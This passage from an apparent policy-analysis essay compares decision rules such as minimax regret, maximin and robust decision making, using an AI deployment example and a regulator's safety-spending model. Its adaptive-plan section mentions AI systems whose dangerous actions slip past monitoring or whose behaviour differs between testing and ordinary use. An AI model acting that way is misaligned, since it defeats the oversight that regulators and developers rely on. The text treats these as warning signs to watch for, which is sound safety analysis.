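The regulator considers 13 possible safety technologies. In some, safety research is more or less productive than expected, or what researchers learn from weaker models applies less well to stronger ones. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also makes models more capable, which Gan calls spillover. A rule's regret is its probability of catastrophe minus that of the best rule for the true technology, in percentage points. Each rule may deprive customers of at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and may delay each stage of progress by at most a year.

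If customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends, the rule with the smallest maximum regret keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety to 14.5% and leaves customers 35.5%. The table gives its results for seven of the technologies.

| Safety technology | Catastrophe risk with no added safety spending | Risk under the chosen rule | Regret in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
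| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Danger continues at full strength | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and safety work grows with total computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Spillover, weak research and poor transfer to stronger models | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 |

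For the ten technologies without spillover, committing to a rule early causes almost no regret. The regulator knows in advance which rules are feasible, and roughly the same one is best whether safety research turns out to be strong or weak. With spillover, extra safety work also speeds up progress, so customers lose less and an informed regulator could require more of it. Learning in advance whether there is spillover would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

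If customers cannot use the freed computing power, the chosen rule cuts capability research to 41%. Its largest regret is then 4.86 points with spillover and 0.15 without. When the other assumptions change, regret is still much larger with spillover, at 7.2 to 10.7 points across 12 variants, compared with at most 1.13 without it.

A rule can have low regret here and still carry high risk. When danger continues at full strength, the chosen rule has zero regret and a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, because none of the permitted rules does better. Measuring regret in percentage points also obscures relative differences when catastrophe is almost certain. In the table's last row, a regret of 0.24 points means a 1.94% chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 2.18%, about a ninth lower. Gan notes that measuring regret by the underlying hazard could rank the rules differently in such cases.

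The model has only one lab and uses the deadline to represent its rivals. It makes the same assumptions for all 13 technologies about how dangerous each level of capability would be without safety research. The exercise therefore covers uncertainty about how well safety research works but leaves out much of the uncertainty about how hard alignment is.

The small regrets also depend on which rules the regulator may consider. The regulator compares only fixed shares, but elsewhere Gan tests rules that give safety a larger share early in the 18 months and a smaller one later. In the baseline, the best of these lowers the risk to about 51%. Measured against that rule, the chosen rule's regret is about 7 points instead of zero.

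## Robust decision making: testing options across many futures

The rules discussed so far choose from a fixed list of options. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a plan that somebody already favours, search for the futures in which it fails, and use what they find to improve it. Researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a combination of several older techniques, including decision analysis, scenarios and computer modelling.

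### How the procedure works

Stakeholders and analysts first agree on which options, uncertainties and measures of success to include, and on which models to use to link options to outcomes. There may be several measures of success because decision-makers may not agree on a single objective (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*). The analysts then run the models hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record how each option performs.

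The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search through the results for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* suggests presenting these clusters of failures as stories about the future, which are easier to discuss than a database. The group then looks for changes to the plan that would prevent the failures, weighs the drawbacks of each change, and tests the revised plan the same way.

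Lempert and colleagues illustrate this with a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, counting it as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rain soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

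The analysts then made the plan adaptive. The agency would make the same early investments but check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and take corrective action if it had. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which failed in 25. A measurement that triggers a planned change, like the five-year check, is called a signpost.

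Scenario discovery can also show that a dispute depends on an assumption nobody is discussing. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that covers insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The government estimates had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the programme saved taxpayers money.

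RDM is a procedure that analysts can use with different decision rules. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote its developers as writing that it "does not determine the best strategy". Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, compares it to the shortcuts people use when they can't do a full calculation, but one suited to institutions, which have time to deliberate at length and must explain their decisions. On this view, RDM doesn't compete with expected value as an account of what makes a choice right. It can still improve choices by adding options that nobody had thought of and showing which disagreements matter.

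### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared expected utility, precaution and three versions of robustness on an invented problem. A town beside a clear lake wants economic development, which brings pollution. The lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, if its phosphorus concentration rises above some unknown level.

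ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise based on their model, sets out the equations. If X is this year's phosphorus concentration, b the natural inflow and L the town's pollution, next year's concentration is

0.2X + b + L

while the lake is below its threshold. At or above the threshold, phosphorus recycled within the lake adds another 0.25 a year. The town gains one point per unit of pollution it allows and loses ten points for every year the lake is cloudy. It also pays a small cost whenever it has to cut pollution.

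The threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and evidence from nearby lakes suggests about 0.8. Natural inflow averages 0.1, so the town could release about 0.62 units a year indefinitely if the threshold were 0.9, but only 0.14 if it were 0.3. Strategy A, which has the highest expected utility for a town that fully trusts the evidence, starts by releasing 0.31 units a year. If the threshold is 0.3, this makes the lake cloudy within a year. Recycling then holds the concentration at around 0.44 even if the town stops polluting, so the damage is effectively permanent.

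The exercise compares this with Strategy G, which starts at 0.01 and keeps a much larger safety margin.

| True threshold | Value of Strategy A | Value of Strategy G | Regret from the worse choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | -310.8 | -17.4 | 293.4 |

These figures come from a partial reconstruction in which the instructor estimated Strategy G's settings from a chart. They show how the argument works but are not Lempert and Collins's own results.

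The first version of robustness gives up some performance under the best estimate to be less sensitive to errors in that estimate. One way is to rank strategies by a weighted average of their regret if the best estimate is right and their regret in the worst case. Based on the two rows of the table, the town should choose Strategy A only if it puts the odds in favour of the optimistic case above about 37 to 1, which means being more than 97% sure.

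Another version looks for a strategy that performs well enough over a wide range of futures. Lempert and Collins count a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. Under that limit, Strategy G passes at every threshold the exercise tests, while Strategy A fails at thresholds below 0.6. The exercise describes such limits as arbitrary, and the table shows that a different limit can change the result. If the limit were 7, Strategy G would fail at a threshold of 0.9.

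The last version favours strategies that keep options open. Lempert and Collins found that all three versions identified similar strategies as the most robust. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the one with the highest expected utility when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. The number of options matters because a town that could choose only between A and G would give up half its gains by being cautious if the threshold turned out to be high. A strategy between the two might avoid most of the danger while giving up less, but the town can choose it only if someone has thought of it.

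Climate policy shows a similar pattern. DICE is a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In a version where warming can shut down a major Atlantic current, maximising expected utility means cutting emissions by about 40% by 2100, while maximising the average of the worst 1% of outcomes means cutting them by about 80%. Policies between the two greatly improve the worst outcomes for a small loss in expected utility. Close to the cautious extreme, though, the planner gives up a lot of expected utility for very little extra protection. Lempert and Collins's advice to give up some average performance is therefore good only up to a point, which analysts have to find by calculating the trade-off.

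### Setting a standard for the AI example

In the deployment example, a future combines one of the three states with a value of the loss multiplier k. Suppose the group counts an option as acceptable if its regret stays within a chosen limit.

| Option | Regret if easy | Regret if safeguards suffice | Regret if hidden hard | Passes in every state if the limit is 60 | Passes in every state if the limit is 100 |
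|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 160 | 300k | Never | Never |
| Deploy with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 60k | If k is at most 1 | If k is at most about 1.67 |
| Delay | 80 | 50 | 0 | Never | Always |

Scenario discovery can be done by hand here. Safeguards fail only when difficulty is hidden and the losses are large. Delay fails at the stricter limit only when alignment is easy. Deploying now fails at both limits in futures where safeguards are enough.

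Which option looks robust depends on the limit. With a limit of 60, deploying with safeguards is the only option that passes in every future if k is no greater than 1, and no option does if k is higher. With a limit of 100, delay always passes, and safeguards also pass if k is no more than about 1.67. Tolerating larger mistakes helps the more cautious option because the largest mistake delay can cause is the loss of 80 points of benefit, however high k is.

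A regulator could defend either limit. The table doesn't show whether giving up 80 points in the easy state is acceptable, and people who disagree about whether to deploy will probably disagree about that too. RDM is useful for making this disagreement explicit, but it can't resolve it.

### An adaptive plan with signposts

When no option passes, the next step is to change the options. An adaptive plan for the example might start with a release under safeguards and specify in advance which signposts would lead the developer to withdraw the system or tighten its limits. The developer could watch for:

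- dangerous actions that the monitoring system missed and investigators found later;
- differences between the system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use;
- the number of essential services that would stop working if the developer withdrew the system;
- a comparable release by a rival, which would change what further delay could achieve.

Each signpost needs a limit, an agreed response, and someone with the authority to act. Unlike the first two, the third signpost doesn't require anyone to detect misalignment. It shows whether the developer can still withdraw the release, so the developer can stop expanding it before people depend on it too heavily.

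We can work out how reliable the signposts would have to be. Let s be the chance that, in the hidden hard state, a signpost leads to withdrawal in time, and suppose that withdrawal is then as good as having delayed from the start. The average regret in that state falls from 60k to

60k(1 − s).

To keep this within 60, s must be at least 1 − 1/k, so the signposts have to work at least half the time if k is 2 and at least 90% of the time if k is 10. False alarms matter much less. If a false alarm in the easy state means the developer gets the 20 points from delay instead of the 80 from safeguards, the average regret there stays within 60 as long as false alarms occur in no more than two thirds of cases. The developer can therefore use very sensitive signposts.

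This calculation probably overstates the adaptive plan's advantage, since withdrawing a system that people already use is likely to be worse than never releasing it. It also treats a warning that comes too late as no warning. How much an adaptive plan improves on a fixed one depends on how early the warning signs appear. The water agency could check every five years because shortages develop slowly. In the lake model, the town can measure the threshold accurately only when the concentration is close to it, so the town learns most when it is already in danger. Hidden alignment difficulty may give even less warning.

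### The case for "good enough"

Users of RDM often combine it with robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that stays good enough over the widest range of futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this as a standard of rational choice in its own right for situations where trying to maximize expected utility may be self-deceptive. The worry is that a plan can be best under someone's best guess but disastrous under other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out.

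That worry is a reason to want robustness, but it doesn't explain why the aim should be "good enough" instead of "best". Starr's domain criterion (1966), for example, chooses the option that is best under the largest share of the possible probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad explain how this differs from robust satisficing by comparing the estimates to voters. Under the domain criterion, each estimate votes only for its favourite option, as in most elections, while under robust satisficing it votes for every option it rates acceptable, as in approval voting.

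Their argument for approval is that it avoids vote-splitting, in which similar candidates take votes from each other and let a third one win. This can happen in the deployment example with k equal to 1. The chance that safeguards suffice stays at 4%, and each possible probability of hidden difficulty between 0 and 96% gets one vote. If the only options are safeguards and delay, safeguards win by 52% to 48%. When deploying now is added, it takes only 5% of the vote, but all of it comes from safeguards, so delay wins by 48% to 47%.

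Now suppose that we count an option as approved under an estimate if its expected payoff is at least 0. Safeguards get 34% approval, deploying now 19% and delay 17%. Adding or removing one option doesn't affect approval of the others, so there is no vote-splitting. This is an advantage when people can divide one policy into several similar ones, as they easily can with AI safeguards.

The advantage depends on using a fixed standard. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, which changes with the list of options. In the example, safeguards fail at both limits once cancelling is an option. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, and they give another reason that applies well to AI. An uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but the regret would be zero because every option would have been equally bad.

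Both arguments for a fixed standard seem right, but somebody still has to choose its level, and that choice affects which option wins by approval. Safeguards win at a standard of 0, delay wins at -50, and deploying now wins at 70. Cancelling is worth -5 in every state, so lowering the standard from 0 to -5 moves it from last place to first, because it then meets the standard under every estimate instead of none.

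Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being robustly good enough could be only a minimum requirement, and that other considerations could decide between options that meet it equally well. That helps with ties, but here cancelling meets the lower standard under more estimates than any other option. They also accept that approval voting may not be the best voting method. A method that needs no standard might do better, and they consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence of satisficing.

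### Hidden weights in the list of futures

Robust satisficing is supposed to work without probabilities, but the number of futures in which an option passes depends on how the analyst lists them. Suppose an analyst tests the example with k at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each of the three states, which makes 15 futures. With a regret limit of 60, safeguards pass in 12 of them and delay passes in 10. But k makes no difference in the easy state or where safeguards suffice, so listing those states five times each is redundant. Listing each of them once leaves seven futures, and safeguards pass in four of these while delay passes in six.

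Counting each future equally has the same effect as assigning them equal probabilities, even though neither analyst has mentioned probability. The first list gives the hidden hard state a third of the weight, and the second gives it five sevenths. Running thousands of simulations doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how many should come from each part of the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to this objection for cases where the analyst counts probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, none of the estimates is correct, so the share that favour an option is not a probability that the option is best. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and note that RDM researchers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply clearly fails when analysts count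 futures, as RDM studies usually do, because exactly one future will come true. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer in that case.

A better defence is to rely less on the count and more on the conditions under which each option fails. Both analysts find that safeguards fail only when difficulty is hidden and k is greater than 1, and that the water plan fails when three particular changes occur together. Decision-makers can then ask how seriously to take those conditions. They still have to consider likelihood, but judging one well-defined danger is more manageable than assigning a probability to every future. Some RDM studies also map which probabilities would favour each option, much as the switching points of about 5% and 50% did for expected value.

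There is also little evidence that RDM leads to better long-term results, a claim its developers have said needs empirical testing. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, existing studies are about how people use and perceive RDM, because the long-term effects of the decisions are not yet known. Evidence that forecasts often fail doesn't show that RDM works.

### RDM and AI so far

Planners have used RDM for water supply, energy and floods, but its uses in AI are still mostly proposals. Ziosi and colleagues write that the use of established risk-management methods in frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", although some researchers have begun to adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation.

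A more specific idea circulating in 2026 is to build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures for AI policy. Policy organisations could adapt it to test their own plans, perhaps with help from a specialist consultancy. The futures would combine events such as a blockade of Taiwan, the loss of its chip factories and a change of government in Washington. But if many organisations relied on the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and AI companies could use a public version to anticipate their critics. The proposal is also more about the strategy of policy organisations than about whether a developer should release a particular system.

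Gan's study of safety spending is closer to that question. It finds that most of the regret comes from spillover, where safety work also speeds up progress, and this resembles a result of scenario discovery. A full RDM study would then revise the rules and test them under many more assumptions about rivals and alignment difficulty. It might, for example, add a rule that changes the share spent on safety when researchers detect spillover.

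The main obstacle to using RDM for AI deployment is building an adequate model. Thorstad says that RDM can be applied to any problem that people understand well enough to model and analyse by computer. The water agency's analysts knew how rain reaches an aquifer, even though they didn't know how much rain would fall. AI researchers have no comparable agreed model of loss of control. Analysts using RDM don't need to agree on one model, because they can use several competing models to work out what each one's assumptions imply. But if all the models omit the way a real failure would happen, every simulation will too, and a plan that passes ten thousand tests may seem much safer than it is.

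## Where the rules disagree on the same decision

Expected value, minimax regret and maximin each select a different option, given the same nine payoffs in the example table. RDM doesn't select an option until someone sets a standard. The table below shows what each rule compares, using the base probabilities and k = 1.

| Rule | What it compares | Deploy now | Deploy with safeguards | Delay | Choice |
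|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expected value | Average payoff | 87 | 76.8 | 18.4 | Deploy now |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 300 | 60 | 80 | Safeguards |
| Maximin | Worst payoff | -400 | -160 | -100 | Delay |
| RDM, regret limit 60 | States passed | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Safeguards |
| RDM, regret limit 100 | States passed | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Safeguards or delay |

Engineers run into the same problem. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, applies six rules to a choice between a low, a medium and a high dike, and each dike wins under at least one rule. The rules disagree because the low dike is best if the sea rises a little and the high dike is best if it rises a lot.

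In the dike example, maximin and minimax regret both choose the medium dike, which does tolerably well at every sea level. Safeguards are nearly that kind of compromise in the AI example, but they lose 160 points in the hidden hard state, while delay loses 100. If better safeguards reduced their loss to below 100, maximin would favour them too, and only expected value would still favour deploying now.

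### Changing one assumption at a time

Some of these choices are much easier to overturn than others. In the next table, d is the value of delay in the easy state, normally 20, and p is the probability of hidden difficulty. Each row changes only one number.

| What changes | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin | RDM, regret limit 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss multiplier k | Safeguards above 5.25, delay above about 98 | Delay above 1.33 | Always delay | Nothing passes above 1 |
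| Value of delay, d | Delay above about 92 | Delay above 40 | Delay unless d is below -160 | Delay also passes from 40 |
| Probability p | Safeguards above about 4.9%, delay above about 50% | No change | No change | No change |

Minimax regret is sensitive to both payoffs. For values of d up to 50, it favours delay whenever

60k > 100 − d.

Two small changes can therefore reverse the choice together even if neither would alone. If the hidden-hard losses are 20% larger and delay is worth 30 instead of 20, the largest regret is 72 for safeguards and 70 for delay, so delay becomes the choice. Either change would have little effect on an expected-value comparison.

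The value of delay, d, could easily be higher than 20, for example if the wait is short. Raising d from 20 to 45 would make a minimax-regret chooser switch to delay, even if the delay reduced the danger no further. But it would raise the expected value of delay only from 18.4 to about 42, less than half that of deploying now.

Only the expected value rule uses the probabilities. Ignoring them makes sense when they are guesses, but is hard to defend when good tests support them.

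### The probabilities behind each choice

A chooser who refuses to state probabilities may still act as if they had some. Game theorists find these probabilities by treating the decision as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the state. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND memorandum, studies decision rules this way. The chooser tries to minimize the loss, nature tries to maximize it, and either may pick at random. Nature's best strategy is a set of probabilities for the states, and the chooser does as well as possible against them.

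For minimax regret, the loss in this game is regret. Suppose nature picks the easy state with probability e and the hidden hard state otherwise. The average regret is then 20e + 60(1 − e) for safeguards and 80e for delay. Nature does the most damage by making the two equal, so that the chooser gains nothing by switching:

20e + 60(1 − e) = 80e, which gives e = 1/2.

Both options then have an average regret of 40, the same limit that the chooser can guarantee by putting two thirds on safeguards and one third on delay. Giving some probability to the state where safeguards suffice would not raise the chooser's regret, because the mixed choice has a regret of only about 17 there. A minimax-regret chooser who can mix options therefore acts as if the easy and hidden hard states were equally likely and the state where safeguards suffice were impossible. At those probabilities, safeguards and delay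 both have an expected value of -40, compared with -150 for deploying now.

Under maximin, the loss is a low payoff. The worst case is always the hidden hard state, because a chooser who delays would get more than -100 in any other state. The chooser therefore acts as if hidden difficulty were certain.

These probabilities are not beliefs. In the regret game, the implied chance of hidden difficulty is 1/(1 + k) for any k above a third, so it falls from 50% to about 9% if the losses become ten times as large. But greater harm is no reason to think a danger less likely. The implied probabilities are still useful as a check. A regulator who would never publicly defend a 50% chance of hidden difficulty should hesitate to adopt a rule that amounts to assuming one.

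If a chooser can't randomize between options, the one that minimax regret selects may not be the best choice under any probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios. The first option has losses of 4, 3 and 3, the second 0, 5 and 2, and the third 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects the first because its loss never exceeds 4. But tossing a coin between the other two would give average losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower in every scenario, so no probabilities could make the first option the best choice. This problem doesn't arise in the AI example. If the chance that safeguards suffice stays at 4%, safeguards are the best choice for any probability of hidden difficulty between about 4.9% and 50%.

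Analysts using RDM implicitly assign probabilities when they choose which futures to list. Doss-Gollin describes a dike that meets the same standard in 70% of futures when analysts spread sea-level rise evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and in 90% when they concentrate on rises of 0.3 to 0.7 metres.

### Using a range of probabilities

People who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and he considers a range of 1% to 99% close to having no probabilities at all.

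Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, built a rule for such cases, starting from a puzzle described by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this preference, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn should give each a 50% chance, the same as in the first.

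Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by the least favourable one. The rule is

max over options [ min over probabilities in the set (expected payoff) ].

With only one probability in the set, this is expected value. With every possible probability in the set, it is maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets a short list of conditions follows this rule for some set of probabilities. One condition, aversion to uncertainty, is that a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. Another is a weaker form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, in which a preference between two options has to stay the same when both are mixed with a third only if the third has the same payoff in every state. This weaker condition covers the earlier case of a regulator who tosses a coin over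 a ban. If a ban is worth the same in every state, the possibility of one doesn't change the company's preference, so that argument for expected value doesn't count against this rule.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a matching rule for regret. The rule calculates each option's average regret under every probability in the set and picks the option whose largest average is smallest. It also becomes expected value when the set contains one probability, and it becomes ordinary minimax regret when the set contains every possible probability.

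Suppose that everyone agrees the chance of hidden difficulty is between 1% and 10%, and that the chance that safeguards suffice stays at 4%.

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Worst expected value | Largest average regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 87 | 42 | 42 | 36.4 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 76.8 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 23.2 |
| Delay | 18.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 78 |

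Both rules now favour safeguards. The worst-case chooser no longer chooses delay, because a 10% chance of hidden difficulty is far from certainty. An expected-value chooser would still need to judge whether the true chance was above or below 4.9%, but the parties no longer have to settle that.

Limiting the probabilities to this range also makes both rules less sensitive to the worst state. The regret rule now selects delay only when k exceeds about 10, compared with 1.33 without the limit. The worst-case rule selects delay when k exceeds about 9, whereas ordinary maximin selects it however small k is. Adding the option to cancel no longer changes either choice.

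But this agreement depends on the range. In this example, every option's expected value falls as hidden difficulty becomes more likely, so the worst-case rule depends only on the top of the range. If the top were below 4.9%, both rules would choose deploying now. If the range ran from 1% to 60%, the worst-case rule would choose delay, while the regret rule would still choose safeguards because it also counts the value lost by delaying when the chance is only 1%.

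In some cases, the regret version also still depends on which options are available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who believes that the chance of her opponent making a particular move is between 25% and 100%. When she has four actions available, minimising regret leaves her indifferent between three of them. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other. This never happens under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

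Probability ranges also help with using evidence, but less than we might expect. Maximin allows every probability, and every probability is still possible after an inconclusive test. This is one way to explain why maximin choosers ignore such tests. A small set of extreme hypotheses has the same problem. Halpern and Leung imagine a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It thinks that either one or ten are broken, and a passer-by reports that the first 990 are fine. If the robot updates each hypothesis separately, it keeps both as before, although ten broken cupcakes is now much less plausible.

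Their solution is to multiply each probability's average regret by a weight that reflects how well that probability predicted the evidence. The warning sign from the discussion of expected value, which is six times as likely under hidden difficulty, would move the range from 1–10% to about 6–40% and reduce the weight on the lower end to 0.7. Safeguards would still be the choice.

Someone still has to set the original range, and a company and its critics may disagree about that too. But they need to agree on less than before, because with a lower end of 1%, both rules favour safeguards for any upper end between about 5% and just under 50%.

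### Why no rule has every attractive property

If each rule has an awkward feature, it is natural to look for a better rule that has none of them. Milnor's work shows that such a rule doesn't exist. Consider three conditions that sound reasonable for a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities:

- Adding an option should not change how the chooser ranks the existing ones.
- Adding the same bonus to every option in one state should not change the choice, because the chooser can't affect the bonus.
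- Listing a state twice, with identical payoffs, should not change the choice.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorems. Milnor proved that only one rule meets the conditions about new options and bonuses, ranks options consistently, ignores the labels on the states, and never selects an option that another beats in every state. That rule treats all the states as equally likely and picks the option with the best average outcome. It fails the condition about listing a state twice, so no rule can meet that condition as well as all the others.

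In the example, giving each state equal probability favours safeguards, which average about -7, compared with -23 for delay and -133 for deploying now. Suppose an analyst splits the hidden hard state in two, according to whether the fault first appears on a weekday or at a weekend. The split changes no payoffs, but with four equally likely states, delay averages -42.5 and safeguards -45, so the choice switches to delay.

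Maximin fails the bonus condition. If an international rescue plan made every option 200 points better in the hidden hard state, the worst payoff would be 40 for safeguards and 10 for delay. Maximin would then switch from delay to safeguards, even though the plan helps all three options equally. Minimax regret meets the bonus condition but fails the condition about new options, as the cancel option showed.

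| Rule | Unaffected by new options | Unaffected by an equal bonus in one state | Unaffected by listing a state twice | Ignores labels on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value with stated probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the copies share one probability | No |

Expected value avoids the conflict by weighting each state by its probability. Swapping the labels "easy" and "hidden hard" matters a great deal to someone who thinks the first is 95% likely and the second 1%. But this requires probabilities, which the parties to a deployment dispute may not have.

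Which condition to give up depends partly on the problem. TU Delft's lecture on engineering decisions, *Games Against Nature* (2010), treats the condition about new options as particularly important and the one about repeated states as not important at all, so it favours equal probabilities. That may suit a field with a standard list of scenarios, but it suits AI deployment badly because nobody has an agreed list of ways that alignment could fail, and a critic could raise the weight on catastrophe just by splitting it into more scenarios.

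The bonus condition is easier to do without. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, think Milnor's version of it has little intuitive appeal, though they replace it with a related independence condition when they derive minimax regret. A defender of maximin can also say that the rescue plan should matter, because it makes the worst state bearable and so removes the reason for so much caution. This defence seems fair, but it assumes the chooser was right to care only about the worst state.

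Puppe and Schlag also show that Milnor's argument for maximin relies on comparing payoffs across states. If even the best result in a bad state is worse than anything that could happen in a good one, Milnor's conditions also permit a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the rest. This is true of the example, where the best payoff in the hidden-hard state is -100 and the worst in the easy state is 20. Ignoring the hidden-hard state would lead to choosing safeguards. The conditions alone therefore can't show that a rational chooser must focus on a catastrophe, though few people would want to ignore one on purpose.

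Later work has found similar conflicts. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that no rule can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. Maximin fails the dominance condition, which requires preferring an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. For example, a version of delay that was worth 90 in the easy state but otherwise unchanged would only tie with ordinary delay under maximin. Maskin studies a refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. But listing the same state twice can change which option this refinement favors.

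### Disagreements about facts, values and standards

The theorems mean that people can disagree about deployment without either side making a logical mistake, though this doesn't make every rule equally good. When people do disagree, it helps to know what they disagree about.

The company and the regulator in the earlier example both maximise expected value, but they disagree about a fact. The company puts the chance of hidden difficulty at 3%, and the regulator puts it at 7%. A study that moved both estimates to the same side of 4.9% would end the dispute.

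Now suppose the regulator accepts the company's 3% estimate but uses minimax regret. The regulator still wants safeguards, and better estimates of the probability won't change that unless they rule out a state altogether. The two sides disagree about which decision rule to use. The company would have to argue that limiting the largest mistake is the wrong aim for a regulator, or that the regulator has misjudged the payoffs.

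A disagreement about values concerns how much the outcomes matter. Two regulators may expect the same patients to go without the same treatments during a delay, but one may give more weight to that loss. If that regulator values delay at 20 in the easy state and the other values it at 45, they will make different choices under minimax regret but the same choice under expected value or maximin. The parties should therefore discuss the rule before spending much time on the payoffs, because the rule determines which disagreements about payoffs affect the choice.

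Real disputes are rarely this clear. The -400 for deploying now combines a forecast of what would happen with a judgment of how bad it would be, and someone who mainly wants more caution may find it easier to argue for a higher probability. Asking each side what finding would change its choice can help separate these issues. An expected-value chooser can name a probability, and a minimax-regret chooser can say how large a loss or how harmful a delay it would take. Someone who follows maximin may answer that only proof that hidden difficulty is impossible would change their choice.

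People who agree on a decision may still respond differently to new evidence. A company that puts the chance of hidden difficulty at 7% and a regulator who uses minimax regret would both choose safeguards today. If new tests lowered the company's estimate to 2%, only the company would want to remove the safeguards. If new evidence showed that the losses would be 50% larger, only the regulator would want to delay deployment.

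## How much risk a delay or a safeguard removes

In the hidden hard state of the example, delay loses 100 points and safeguards lose 160. A modest change to either number can change how the options rank. If delay also lost 160, safeguards would be at least as good in every state and better in two, so delay could be ruled out. If waiting let a careless rival release a similar system and delay's loss rose to 300, even a maximin chooser would use safeguards.

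| Delay's payoff if hidden hard | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin | RDM, regret limit 60 |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deploy now | Delay | Delay | Nothing passes |
| -100 (original) | Deploy now | Safeguards | Delay | Safeguards |
| -160 | Deploy now | Safeguards | Safeguards and delay tie | Safeguards |
| -300 | Deploy now | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

At the base probabilities, even a delay that prevented all the harm would be worth only 19.4, so the expected-value choice stays the same. But such a delay would beat safeguards once the probability of hidden difficulty passed about 27%, compared with about 50% in the original table.

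The value of delay depends on how often testing during the wait finds the fault. The loss of 100 in the discussion of maximin is the expected loss if testing finds the fault 75% of the time and a missed fault leads to a loss of 400. If testing finds the fault only 60% of the time, delay is no better than safeguards in the hidden hard state. A minimax-regret chooser would delay only if testing found the fault more than 80% of the time.

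### State risk and step risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state risk, which builds up with time, from step risk, which comes with each advance. It compares them to the dangers of a climbing expedition, where each day high on the mountain carries state risk and each stretch of climbing carries step risk. A slower climber spends more days high on the mountain but still has to climb the same stretches.

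Suppose a lab spends t months at some capability level, where the danger is h a month, and that reaching the level carries a one-off danger k. Its total hazard H is the sum, over all the levels it passes through, of

h × t + k,

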